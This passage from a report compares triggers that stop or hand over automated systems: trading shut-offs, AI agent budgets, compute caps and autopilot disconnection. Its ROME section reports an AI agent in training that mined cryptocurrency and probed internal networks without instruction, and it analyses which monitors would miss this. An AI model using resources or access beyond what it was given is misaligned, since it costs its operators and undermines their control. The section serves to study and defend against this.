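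Neither Tail-CRC nor Conformal Thinking tests a handover to a person. The process ends when an answer is withheld, and Wang and colleagues count problems stopped by the lower threshold as wrong in their accuracy figures. For 1,000 problems like those in Omni-MATH, Tail-CRC's results at the lower cap would mean 167 right answers, 58 wrong ones and 775 problems with no answer returned. The model would produce no valid answer to 404 of these. It would withhold its answers to the other 371, and about a third of those answers would be right. A mathematician who took over might find the withheld answers useful, or might be misled by the two-thirds that are wrong. Neither study measured how long such a person would need or how often they would get the answer right.

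## Automatic shut-off of trading algorithms

European Union law requires a firm's algorithmic trading system to switch itself off after a preset number of repeated executions (completed trades) and stay off until a designated employee switches it back on. The trigger is a count, like a token limit, rather than an estimate of uncertainty. An accident at an American firm without such a limit shows how much one can matter.

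### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because of a software fault that lasted about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the accident in an order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

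The fault was in SMARS, a program that took in customers' orders and sent smaller orders to the exchanges to fill them. SMARS still contained old code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded for each customer order and stopped when the order was full. In 2005 Knight moved this counter to another part of SMARS and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

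In July 2012 Knight installed new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight SMARS servers, and nobody noticed. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation.

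On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused setting started Power Peg, which no longer had a counter and so kept sending orders for customers whose orders it had already filled. Another part of Knight's system recorded that these orders were filled but did not pass the information to SMARS. Processing 212 small customer orders led to more than 4 million executions in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy back.

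Between about 8:01 and the market open at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent a group of employees 97 emails naming SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the open, senior employees saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders. Its monitoring program gave no automatic alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when volume was high.

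Technicians then searched for the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

The SEC found that Knight had no adequate check on what SMARS sent out, such as a comparison of the orders entering and leaving it. Knight also had no procedure for halting SMARS when it behaved abnormally, and no firm-wide capital limit that would automatically block orders. The firm knew how to build such controls, since one of its trading groups had an automatic shut-off for certain strategies that exceeded their profit and loss limits.

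### What an early stop could have saved

Over the 45 minutes, Knight averaged about 1,480 executions and $170,000 of eventual losses per second. Its unwanted positions grew by almost $2.5 million per second, so at that rate the account would have passed its $2 million limit in less than a second. The table gives rough estimates for earlier stops.

| SMARS stops after | Executions | Estimated loss |
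|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 7,400 | $0.9 million |
| 1 minute | 89,000 | $10 million |
| 10 minutes | 890,000 | $102 million |
| 45 minutes (actual) | 4 million | $460 million |

These estimates assume a constant rate of trading and a loss proportional to the number of trades. The technicians' mistaken fix sent more orders to Power Peg partway through, so the early minutes may have been slower than average. Small positions are also usually cheaper to sell off than large ones, because a large sale pushes down the price. For both reasons, an early stop would probably have saved more than the table shows, though trading may have been unusually heavy just after the market opened.

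A limit on the number of executions per customer order would have worked without a timer. Knight averaged almost 19,000 executions per customer order. If SMARS had stopped working on each order after 100 executions, the 212 orders could have produced at most 21,200 executions. The limit of 100 is invented, but it should be generous for a small investor's order. By the same rough calculation, the loss would have been about $2.4 million.

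Such a ceiling has to be separate from the code it limits. Power Peg's original counter also limited activity, but an ordinary software change disabled it without anyone noticing. A separate program that counted the orders leaving the firm would still have worked, whatever had gone wrong inside SMARS.

### The American and European rules

Knight failed despite existing regulation. The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, and most of it applied from July 2011. It covers brokers that can trade directly on an exchange or give their customers that access. The EU's requirements are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017). The table compares them with the American rule as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011). The European column uses the version that the United Kingdom kept after leaving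 the EU, and both columns may omit later amendments.

| Control | US Rule 15c3-5 | EU Regulation 2017/589 |
|---|---|---|
| Money at risk | Reject orders above preset credit or capital limits for each customer and for the firm | Block or cancel orders that could break the firm's own risk limits |
| Faulty single orders | Reject orders outside price or size limits | Block orders outside price limits and cap their value and size |
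| Bursts of orders | Apply price or size limits over a short period and reject apparent duplicates | Cap the number of messages sent to an exchange |
| Repeated executions | No specific limit | Disable the system after a preset number, until a designated employee re-enables it |
| Emergency cancellation | No specific requirement | Be able to cancel all unexecuted orders immediately |
| Information for staff | Immediate reports of completed trades | Alerts within five seconds of an unexpected event |

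The American rule has many of the same requirements but does not require a shut-off. A control that rejected duplicate orders would have blocked most of the orders Power Peg sent, and the SEC found that Knight had broken the rule by not having one. But a program whose orders are rejected can keep generating new ones, and any that look normal may still get through. The European limit on repeated executions, which the regulation calls a throttle, stops the program itself.

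Unlike an automatic shut-off, the European power to cancel all open orders, called kill functionality, works only when a person decides to use it. It cannot reverse trades that have already gone through. If someone at Knight had stopped SMARS and cancelled its open orders after five minutes, the firm would already have lost about $50 million at its average rate of loss.

Article 15 of the European regulation lets the firm set the number of repeated executions, so the protection depends on how well the firm chooses it. The article also doesn't specify what the designated employee must check before restarting the system, whereas a single order blocked by the firm's controls can be sent only if the risk management function verifies it and a designated person authorises it. Restarting seems to need the stricter check, since a faulty system can release far more than one bad order. Knight's technicians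 misdiagnosed the fault, and they might have restarted SMARS if that had been their job. With a ceiling in place, however, the system would have stopped again at the ceiling after each mistaken restart.

Even with a rule in place, a firm can miss gaps in its own controls. Knight's compliance department reviewed its controls before the American rule took effect and concluded that they were sufficient. The review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013).

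The British version of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* has also continued to change. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British regulator, says the chapter on the resilience of trading systems in its version was last updated on 23 October 2025. A firm therefore has to check the current wording in each country where it trades.

### Choosing the number

A firm can set its ceiling from a log of normal activity, just as an operator sets a compute ceiling. In an invented example, a firm records how many orders its program sends in the busiest minute of each day over a year of 250 trading days. The figure is usually about 2,000. It exceeds 4,000 on 12 days, when trading is heavy but legitimate, and never exceeds 10,000. The firm is considering a tight ceiling of 4,000 orders per minute and a loose one of 12,000.

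Suppose a fault makes the program send 1,000 orders per second, each losing $5. The tight ceiling stops it after 4 seconds and a loss of $20,000, and the loose one after 12 seconds and a loss of $60,000. But the tight ceiling also stops trading on the 12 busy days. If each unnecessary stop costs $8,000 in lost business, the firm loses $96,000 a year. The tight ceiling saves $40,000 per fault, so it would pay for itself only if the firm had more than two such faults a year.

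A slower fault that sends 10,000 faulty orders per minute never reaches the loose ceiling, so the program loses $50,000 every minute until someone notices. After half an hour the loss is $1.5 million. The tight ceiling would stop the program after 24 seconds, again with a loss of $20,000. Preventing one such fault would save enough to pay for about 15 years of unnecessary stops. The main risk of a loose ceiling is therefore that it never stops a slower fault, rather than that it allows a fast fault a few extra seconds.

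A firm can avoid part of this dilemma by limiting how many orders its program sends to the exchanges for each customer order. Both kinds of order increase on a busy day, but the ratio between them should change much less, so the firm can set a tight limit without stopping trade whenever the market is busy. The SEC criticised Knight for lacking a similar comparison between incoming and outgoing orders. This limit doesn't help a firm that trades only for itself, which has no customer orders.

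### Errors that a count misses

A limit on the number of orders can stop a trading program even when the program cannot detect its own mistake. Power Peg did not calculate a probability of error, so it had no value to compare with an uncertainty threshold. Each of its orders was valid in form, and only the number of orders showed that something was wrong.

For the same reason, a count can't detect a few large mistakes. A program that sends three orders for a million shares each, instead of a thousand each, stays far below any limit on messages or repeated executions. The American and European rules therefore also require limits on the price and size of orders.

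A count of orders may also miss a normal number of orders based on wrong information. In October 2011, ten months before the SMARS accident, Knight ran a weekend test of its disaster recovery system. The following Monday morning, one of its trading desks mistakenly used the test data to generate real price quotes, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. The SEC did not report how many quotes the desk sent, but a program can quote wrong prices without sending more messages than usual. Knight could have caught the error by checking whether its data were current, but it had no mechanism for doing so.

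### When many firms stop at once

Traders who stand ready to buy and sell keep a market working, so shutting off their programs can harm everyone else. The strongest evidence for this objection comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures trading, gave their account in *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010).

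At 2:32 p.m., with the market already falling, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. As prices fell, high-speed traders began passing the same contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The program responded to the higher volume by selling faster, and it finished in 20 minutes. The company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts when it also considered price and time.

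The 9% target limited the program's trading only in proportion to everyone else's, so the limit rose just as the market came under strain. A firm that caps its activity at a share of current market volume takes the same risk. A fixed limit on contracts per minute would have slowed the sale, however much other traders bought and sold.

At 2:45:28 the futures exchange automatically paused trading in these contracts for five seconds. Prices then stabilised and began to recover. In the stock market, many firms' own trading programs had paused because prices had moved beyond preset limits. These programs reacted to price changes rather than to an estimate of uncertainty or a count of orders, but the pause was meant to hand over to traders and risk managers, giving them time to assess the market before trading resumed.

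The staff who took over had to work out whether the prices were real or the result of bad data, how much their firms could lose, and whether the exchanges would later cancel some trades. Several firms feared there had been a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Some firms offered worse prices or traded smaller amounts, and a significant number withdrew completely. Others switched to manual trading but could follow only some of their usual securities, because volume had risen almost tenfold.

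Sell orders kept arriving, including automatic ones that small investors had set to limit their losses. With few real buyers left, some shares sold for a cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. But over 98% of the shares traded in that period sold within 10% of their 2:40 price.

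The timing supports the view that the firms' withdrawal made matters worse. The futures were already recovering after 2:45 p.m. while some individual shares were still collapsing, so the fall in the overall market can't fully explain those collapses. But the automatic pauses were temporary, and people at the firms then decided to stay out. The CFTC and SEC also relied on interviews with the firms for this part of their account, and nobody can know what would have happened if the programs had kept trading. They might have supported prices or lost heavily by trading on false data.

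The pause on the futures exchange did less harm because it stopped buyers and sellers together. When individual firms withdraw, the remaining sellers can keep trading in a market with hardly any buyers. Activity ceilings could cause the same problem if many firms based them on ordinary trading days, since a tenfold rise in volume would trip them all at about the same time. Ceilings on the number of executions per customer order would be less likely to cause this problem.

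The objection is much weaker when only one firm has a fault. SMARS normally accounted for about 1% of trading in US-listed shares, so the market could have kept working without it on 1 August 2012. The European Commission's regulation requires a firm to be able to shut down its algorithms without creating disorderly trading conditions, but no firm can guarantee orderly trading if its competitors stop at the same moment, so some of the responsibility falls on the exchanges. A companion regulation, which appears in the British rulebook as the FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), requires exchanges to limit how many orders each member can send per second and to have mechanisms for managing sharp price movements.

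## Limits on the computing and spending of AI agents

An *AI agent* is a language model that works through a task in a loop, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. It is harder to predict than a trading program, whose operator can learn from a log what a normal day looks like because the program repeats a few kinds of action. As OpenAI's *Running agents* explains, the software calls the model, runs any tools the model requests, adds the results to the conversation and calls the model again. Each pass is called a turn. The loop ends when the model replies without requesting another tool.

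A model keeps running as long as it keeps requesting tools. Avilla (2026), in *Budgets*, a tutorial for Anthropic's agent platform, gives the examples of a research task that drifts into another hundred web pages and a programming agent that repeats an unreliable test until morning.

Long runs also cost more per turn. The software usually resends the whole conversation with each turn, so if every turn adds 2,000 tokens, the model processes 110,000 tokens over 10 turns and 10.1 million over 100, about 92 times as many. Providers can store repeated text and process it more cheaply.

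Some agents can start other agents, called subagents, to work on parts of a task. If an agent starts five subagents and each of those starts five more, 31 agents are running. A limit of $5 per agent would then allow $155 in total, so a useful limit has to apply to the group's combined spending.

### What happens at the limit

Developers can limit an agent's turns, tokens, spending or time. The table shows some of the limits that OpenAI and Anthropic offered in 2026. The entries for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, come from the company's *CLI reference*, and the task budget comes from its *Task budgets*. None of these limits uses the model's uncertainty as a trigger.

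| Limit | What it counts | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI turn limit | Turns in one run | The run ends with an error or a message the developer prepared |
| OpenAI tool timeout | Time taken by one tool call | The software can raise an error |
| Claude Code turn limit | Turns in one run | The run stops |
| Claude Code spending limit | Estimated cost, including subagents | The run stops, along with any subagents in the background |
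| Anthropic session budget | List price of all tokens in one session | The session pauses and keeps its files and conversation |
| Anthropic task budget | Tokens the model generates and new tool results it reads | The model sees a countdown, but nothing stops it |

A hard stop is the simplest response, but it may leave a person with half-finished work. The session budget is closer to a handover, because someone can inspect the work and then raise the limit. Avilla demonstrates this with an agent that researches a software market. With a budget of 10 cents, the agent made 11 tool calls and paused before writing anything. After Avilla raised the budget to $5, the agent continued from the same point and finished the report at a total cost of $1.83.

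The agent was working normally when it paused, and the task needed about 18 times the original budget. Avilla set the budget low so that the pause would happen quickly, but an operator who guesses a budget could set it too low by accident. The operator could also learn little about the quality of the work from the pause, since the record contained only searches by then.

After the pause, the platform can notify another program, which may raise the budget automatically, so a person doesn't necessarily decide what happens next. The European rule for trading algorithms is stricter because it requires a designated employee to restart the system.

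Spending can also exceed these limits. Anthropic's platform checks the session budget between calls to the model, so the call that crosses the limit still finishes. Avilla's agent had spent 12 cents when it paused at its 10-cent budget. A limit smaller than the cost of a single call can't work precisely. In a developer's test of Claude Code, described in LinuxJedi's *When the docs fall short*, a 1-cent limit stopped the run only after it had cost about 8.4 cents. The model had generated only 48 tokens, but the software had also sent it about 32,000 tokens of other text.

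The task budget relies on the model to limit itself. It shows the model how many tokens remain, so that the model can summarise its findings before the tokens run out. Anthropic warns that the model may exceed the budget when stopping mid-action would be more disruptive than finishing. Developers who need a firm limit must add one, such as the token cap on each reply. Moon's small models barely responded to a confidence threshold in the prompt, which is a reason to test whether a model follows a countdown. A countdown may be easier to follow, though, because the model doesn't have to estimate how many tokens are left.

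Anthropic recommends setting the task budget by measuring the tokens used on a representative set of tasks and starting at the 99th percentile, which is the baseline method described earlier for compute ceilings. The budget counts each piece of text only once, even when the software sends it again with every call. In Anthropic's example, an agent uses 19,000 tokens of a 100,000-token budget over three calls, while the software sends about 20,800 tokens of input. The gap would widen in a longer run, so the budget is a poor measure of total computing.

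Some of these limits apply only if the developer sets them. Claude Code has no turn limit by default, and developers can't add a budget to a session on Anthropic's platform after it starts. Each budget covers only one session, so 1,000 sessions with a $5 budget each could cost $5,000. Organisations also need a wider limit, such as the monthly cap that Anthropic's *Set a spend limit* describes for Claude's work in shared Slack channels.

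A resource limit also can't prevent a harmful action that takes a single tool call, such as deleting a database. For such actions, OpenAI's software can pause and ask a person to approve the call. The type of action triggers this pause, regardless of the agent's confidence or spending.

### The ROME incident

*Let It Flow* (2025), a report by a team affiliated with Alibaba, describes an agent that used its training hardware for a purpose nobody had given it. While the team was using reinforcement learning to train ROME, a model for programming and other tasks that involve tools, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. They included attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, which uses large amounts of computing to earn digital money.

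The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. But the violations returned at irregular intervals over several training runs, so they compared the firewall's timestamps with their own records. The suspicious traffic consistently occurred while the agent was calling tools and running code, and they found in the logs that the agent had started the calls that led to it. Mining was not part of the instructions for any task and was not needed to complete one.

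The matching times and logs are good evidence that the agent's actions caused the traffic, but weaker evidence of why it acted this way. The team attributes the behaviour to training with tools, but describes no experiment that isolates the cause. It also says the mining diverted computing from training and raised costs, without giving an amount.

The alarm that revealed the incident measured neither uncertainty nor computing use. Limits on turns or tokens would probably have missed the mining, because one tool call can start a program that runs for hours while the model generates nothing. Anthropic's session budget would miss such a program for the same reason, since it counts only the cost of the model's tokens. To detect mining, a limit has to count the computing used by the programs an agent starts.

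Some of that data may have been available, because the team ran its agents in *sandboxes*, isolated environments for running code, and its software could report the resource use of any running sandbox. A baseline built from such figures might have caught the mining, depending on what it covered, but *Let It Flow* does not address this.

A ceiling on total hardware use could easily have failed to detect the mining. Suppose the servers are normally 85% to 95% busy and mining takes 4% of their capacity. If the mining displaces training, total use doesn't change. If it runs on top of training, total use may still stay within the normal range.

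A ceiling for each training episode would be more sensitive. If 99% of episodes normally use less than 40 minutes of processor time, three hours of mining would stand out, but 20 minutes might not. Because the violations recurred over several runs, a baseline from those runs might already have included mining.

Even a good baseline for computing use would not have revealed attempts to reach an internal network, because they use hardly any computing. The firewall detected both kinds of violation. The team then trained the model on scenarios with hidden security risks, paired with examples of safe behaviour.

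### A design that combines uncertainty with a safety budget

An agent could use both kinds of trigger, handing over when it is too uncertain or when it has done too much. Lim (2026), in *A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience*, proposes a rule of this kind for Climate RADAR, a system that turns data about floods and heatwaves into advice for residents, volunteers and city staff. It would act without approval only if all three of these conditions held:

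1. Its uncertainty is no higher than a set threshold.
2. The potential harm, calculated as the number of people exposed times the severity of the hazard, is no higher than a second threshold.
3. The action fits within the remaining safety budget.

If any condition fails, the system sends the case to an operator with a summary of the evidence behind it.

The safety budget limits the system's actions rather than its computing. The first alerts may reach at most 20% of the people at risk within two minutes, and older residents or those with limited mobility may receive at most two alerts an hour. An operator must approve citywide sirens and the opening of shelters. The rule combines uncertainty with a limit on activity, similar to a cap on the number of orders a trading program can send.

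Suppose, with invented numbers, that a river threatens a district of 10,000 people. The system rates the severity at 0.3, so the potential harm is 3,000, below a threshold of 4,000. Its uncertainty is 0.10, below a threshold of 0.15. It proposes to warn the 1,500 people closest to the river, and the safety budget allows 2,000 messages in the first two minutes. The potential harm, the uncertainty and the number of messages are all within their limits, so the system sends the warning.

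Ten minutes later a river gauge fails and uncertainty rises to 0.25. The system sends its next proposed warning to an operator, with the data sources and its estimate of uncertainty. If the gauge had instead confirmed that the river was rising fast, the severity might have reached 0.6 and the potential harm 6,000. The system would then have sent the operator the case even though it had become more certain.

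Because large emergencies exceed the harm threshold, this second handover sends them to operators just when operators are busiest and a late warning could do the most damage. Lim wants the system to treat a missed hazard as worse than a false alarm, but a warning that waits in a queue may have the same effect as a missed hazard. The rule needs a response for cases that an operator doesn't answer in time.

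Separate thresholds can also refer the wrong cases. With the invented thresholds above, the system would act alone at an uncertainty of 0.14 and a potential harm of 3,900, but would consult an operator at an uncertainty of 0.16 and a potential harm of 100. If uncertainty were the probability of error and potential harm the loss from an error, the expected losses would be 546 and 16 respectively, and Chow's rule would refer the first case before the second. Lim's two quantities don't measure exactly that probability and loss, but multiplying them would reflect the stakes better than checking each separately.

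Adding conditions also increases the number of handovers. If each of the three conditions fails independently in 10% of cases, the operator receives about 27% of cases (1 − 0.9³). A joint trigger would probably catch more errors than any single condition simply because it hands over more cases. A fair test would adjust the thresholds so that each version handed over the same number of cases, then count the errors that remained after the operators' decisions.

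Lim reports no such test. The evaluation compared Climate RADAR with existing dashboard-based procedures, using simulations, a study with 52 participants and a pilot with a city. The share of people who took the recommended protective action rose from 41.9% to 79.4%, and the median response time fell from 20.3 to 11.7 minutes. These results suggest that people responded better to the system's advice, but they don't show whether the system handed over the right cases.

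Lim also planned to test the system without the risk model, the safety checks and the component that manages actions, removing one at a time, but reports no results. The part of the system that would act alone under the three-part rule is left for future work. The reported calibration test does not show whether the uncertainty threshold would work, because it compares predicted risk with how often people acted. A threshold for issuing warnings should be tested against how often the hazard occurred.

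*Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (Kang, Yang and Amin, 2025) proposes that systems with several AI components should pass uncertain or high-risk cases to people and obey safety limits that software can enforce. The framework treats these as separate requirements, so it leaves open how a system should combine them in a single decision.

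### Limits on total computing

Unlike an agent's budget, which limits one task, the limits in some laws and policy proposals apply to the computing behind an entire model. They are usually set in basic arithmetic operations, known as FLOP.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Passing this threshold gives the developer additional duties but does not shut the model down, so it is not a form of self-limitation. The threshold also has little to do with whether an agent is stuck in a loop. A language model uses roughly two operations per parameter for each token it generates, so generating 64,000 tokens with a 100-billion-parameter model takes about 10^16 operations, only a billionth of the threshold.

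In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, Anthony Aguirre calls for limiting the total computing that goes into any model's output to 10^27 operations, and the speed at which a model runs to 10^20 operations per second. He wants these limits to prevent superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), which he expects to be uncontrollable.

In one part of the proposal, which resembles a handover, chips could carry a licence for a fixed amount of training or use, after which the operator would need new permission. If each licence covered only a small amount, a regulator could switch a model off by refusing to renew the licence. The trigger is still the amount of computing, so the operator would need permission as often for a model that is working well as for one that is failing.

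Aguirre argues for a cap on computing mainly because computing can be measured and depends on scarce chips from a few companies, while capability is hard to define in law. He acknowledges that computing is only a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. Better algorithms could make a model below the cap dangerous, and faster hardware would bring smaller and smaller groups of chips under the rules.

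Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, point out that restrictions on training do little once someone has trained a dangerous model. Governments would then have to restrict the model's use, for example to prevent it from carrying out AI research without supervision.

Researchers disagree about whether such caps can be enforced yet. Aguirre argues that the relevant chips already have the features needed for a first version. Barnett and colleagues rate the technology for defining computing thresholds and for restricting whole data centres as ready. They give controls built into chips their lowest rating, which is for technology that has no working prototype or has important details still undefined. They call these ratings preliminary. If the ratings are right, governments could already limit computing at large data centres, but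 the metered licences that Aguirre proposes would need more development.

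## Autopilots that disconnect when sensors disagree

Flight software often decides when to disconnect the autopilot by comparing sensors that measure the same thing. If their readings differ by more than a set amount, at least one of them is wrong. Sensor disagreement is therefore an uncertainty trigger, although the software never calculates a probability of error. When the autopilot disconnects, the pilots must take over at once because the aircraft has to keep flying, whereas an AI agent that reaches its spending limit can wait for someone to look at its work.

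In 2009 an Airbus autopilot disconnected as designed, but the pilots lost control of an aircraft whose only fault was incorrect speed readings. The opposite failure occurred in 2018 and 2019, when an automatic function on the Boeing 737 MAX relied on a single faulty sensor and kept pushing the nose down when it should have stopped.

### How three speed sensors vote

The French accident investigation authority (BEA) examined the first case in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), which explains how the aircraft, an Airbus A330, handles conflicting speeds. The aircraft has three Pitot probes, which measure the pressure of the oncoming air, and each supplies a separate speed calculation. The flight-control computers normally use the middle value. If one speed differs too much from the other two, the computers reject it and average the remaining pair. If those two then differ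 too much, the computers reject both and switch to a different set of control rules.

Under the usual rules, called normal law, the aircraft can't stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. A stall is a loss of lift that occurs when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, is too steep. Under the fallback rules, called alternate law, the software only warns of a stall. The autopilot also disconnects if it has fewer than two valid airspeed readings.

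Voting works well if only one probe fails. Suppose the three speeds are 275, 272 and 150 knots. The computers reject the 150 and use 273.5. But if two probes ice up and both give 150, the computers may reject the correct 275 instead. To catch some of these cases, the computers switch to alternate law if the chosen speed falls by more than 30 knots in one second.

### Air France Flight 447

On the night of 1 June 2009, Flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two co-pilots were at the controls. Ice crystals then probably blocked the Pitot probes. Times in the table are measured from the moment the autopilot disconnected.

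| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The autopilot disconnects, then the automatic thrust control. The co-pilot on the right takes over |
| 5 seconds | A stall warning sounds briefly |
| 11 seconds | The other co-pilot says that they have lost the speeds |
| 31 seconds | The left-hand speed display is correct again, at 223 knots |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning returns and sounds for 54 seconds |
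| About 1 minute | All three displayed speeds agree, at 185 knots |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns. The aircraft is soon falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea, killing everyone on board |

The fault that set off the handover lasted only about a minute. Air France's procedure for unreliable speeds was to fly by thrust and pitch (the angle of the nose above the horizon), neither of which depends on the Pitot probes. The co-pilot who was flying instead pulled the nose up from about 2.5 to 11 degrees. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute and lost speed. By the time all three speed readings agreed again, it was outside the conditions in which it could fly safely.

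The automation also left the aircraft in a poor state for a handover. It had just reduced thrust to slow the aircraft slightly, and when it disconnected, the software held thrust at that level, which was too low for level flight. The pilot didn't release the hold until 18 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

The BEA found that the disconnection was much easier to notice than the false speeds that had caused it. A check designed for events such as iced probes had made the software change its control rules, but no message on the pilots' screen named that cause. The screen listed consequences, including a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have led the pilots to think that flying too fast was the main danger. Both pilots noticed that the speeds were wrong, but neither called for the procedure. Another alarm, unrelated to the stall, sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds.

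The automation had in effect moved to advisory-only mode, and its bad advice may have made things worse. The flight director, a pair of bars that shows the pilot how to steer, disappeared when the airspeed readings conflicted and returned automatically when two of them agreed. Its target setting had changed in the meantime. Before the second stall warning, the bars were directing a climb of 1,400 feet per minute instead of a constant altitude, and neither pilot mentioned the change. The BEA considers it likely that the co-pilot followed the bars.

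The stall warning also limited itself. When all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, the software treats the angle of attack as invalid and silences the warning to prevent false alarms. A pilot therefore can't tell from silence alone whether the danger has passed or the system lacks data. Flight 447 stalled so deeply that the warning stopped in flight. When the co-pilot later correctly lowered the nose, the speeds became valid and the warning started again.

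The BEA could not establish why the co-pilot kept pulling back. He may have been concentrating on keeping the wings level, for example, or may have thought the aircraft was going too fast. But the investigators regarded the initial surprise as normal for any crew. They also studied other flights on which A330s and the related A340s lost their speed readings while cruising. The crews on those flights did not apply the emergency manoeuvre, and almost all those that heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant, so the problem was not limited to two unusually poor pilots.

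Keeping the autopilot engaged is also unsafe if it continues to use false readings. The BEA also describes the 1996 loss of a Birgenair Boeing 757 after one Pitot probe was blocked, probably by insects. The captain's display showed a falsely high speed, so the autopilot raised the nose and the automatic throttle cut thrust. The crew disconnected the autopilot too late, and the aircraft crashed into the sea.

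Better probes would have made the handover less likely. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, Airbus and Air France knew of the probes' weakness and had begun modifying aircraft two days before the accident. The European regulator had decided not to require the change.

### The 737 MAX before the redesign

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and farther forward. Near a stall, the engines make the control column feel lighter than US rules allow. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack passes a threshold, MCAS tilts the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down and make the column feel heavier. It activates only when a pilot is flying manually with the flaps up.

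Lion Air Flight 610 crashed shortly after take-off on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 also crashed shortly after take-off, on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. Both aircraft were 737 MAXs, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then grounded. In its final review, the FAA (2020) found that both crashes began with false data from a single angle-of-attack sensor. On the Lion Air aircraft, a repairer had miscalibrated the sensor. AVweb's *Boeing Faulted, Not the Pilots* reports that the Ethiopian authorities' preliminary findings blamed MCAS, the failure of one sensor and insufficient training.

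A false reading might not have been fatal if MCAS had acted only once, but like the faulty trading code at Knight Capital, it had no effective limit on repetition. Each command moved the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees per second, so a full command took about nine seconds. The pilots could interrupt it with switches on the control wheel, but releasing them reset MCAS, and five seconds later it pushed the nose down again. Each command added to the last, regardless of how far the stabiliser had already moved, until the pilots could no longer counter the effect with the control column alone.

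The last safeguard was a pair of switches that cut power to the stabiliser motor. The crew on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight faced the same fault, used these switches and landed safely, the only one of the three crews to keep control. The FAA concluded from that flight that an average crew could deal with the problem, and on 7 November 2018 it ordered airlines to use a revised procedure. The Ethiopian aircraft crashed four months later, even though its crew had a written warning.

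### The redesigned system

Boeing's new software compares the readings from two angle-of-attack sensors and limits how much MCAS can do. Several of the limits also affect Speed Trim, a related function that adjusts the stabiliser as airspeed changes.

| Trigger | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between the two sensors | More than 5.5 degrees for a set time | Disable MCAS and Speed Trim for the rest of the flight |
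| Repeated activation | One command, of up to 2.5 degrees, for each period at a high angle of attack | Allow no more until the angle has fallen well below the threshold |
| Total stabiliser movement | A set distance from its position when MCAS first acted | Disable MCAS and Speed Trim for the rest of the flight |

The first row is an uncertainty threshold, and the other two limit activity. The comparison can't detect an error that both sensors share, but the activity limits still restrict how MCAS can respond to it. The FAA does not expect MCAS ever to reach the limit on total movement, but if it did, the pilots should still be able to control the aircraft with the column alone.

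Boeing derived the 5.5-degree threshold from the sensors' mechanical and electrical tolerances and from normal differences in airflow between the two sides of the aircraft. A much smaller threshold would disable MCAS on flights where both sensors were working, and a much larger one would let more false readings through. Two sensors are not enough to identify which reading is wrong, so the software disables MCAS when they disagree.

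When the sensors differ by less than that, the software takes the middle of three numbers: the two current readings and its previous result. If the previous result was 4 degrees and the left sensor stays at 4 while the right one swings between 2 and 8, the result stays at 4. This keeps MCAS from reacting to every swing of one unsteady sensor.

If the software disables MCAS, the pilots see a caution and a light marked "SPEED TRIM FAIL", but they don't have to do anything immediately. They can continue without MCAS because it matters only in unusual manoeuvres, and in the FAA's tests the aircraft's basic stall behaviour met the agency's rules with or without it. A cautious threshold is therefore practical for MCAS, whereas an autopilot that disconnects over a small disagreement gives the crew far more to do.

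Pilots see a separate message that the sensors disagree if the readings differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. If the readings stayed 7 degrees apart, MCAS would shut down but this message would not appear. On the original aircraft, the message worked only if the airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack gauge, so some aircraft could measure the disagreement without acting on it or alerting the pilots.

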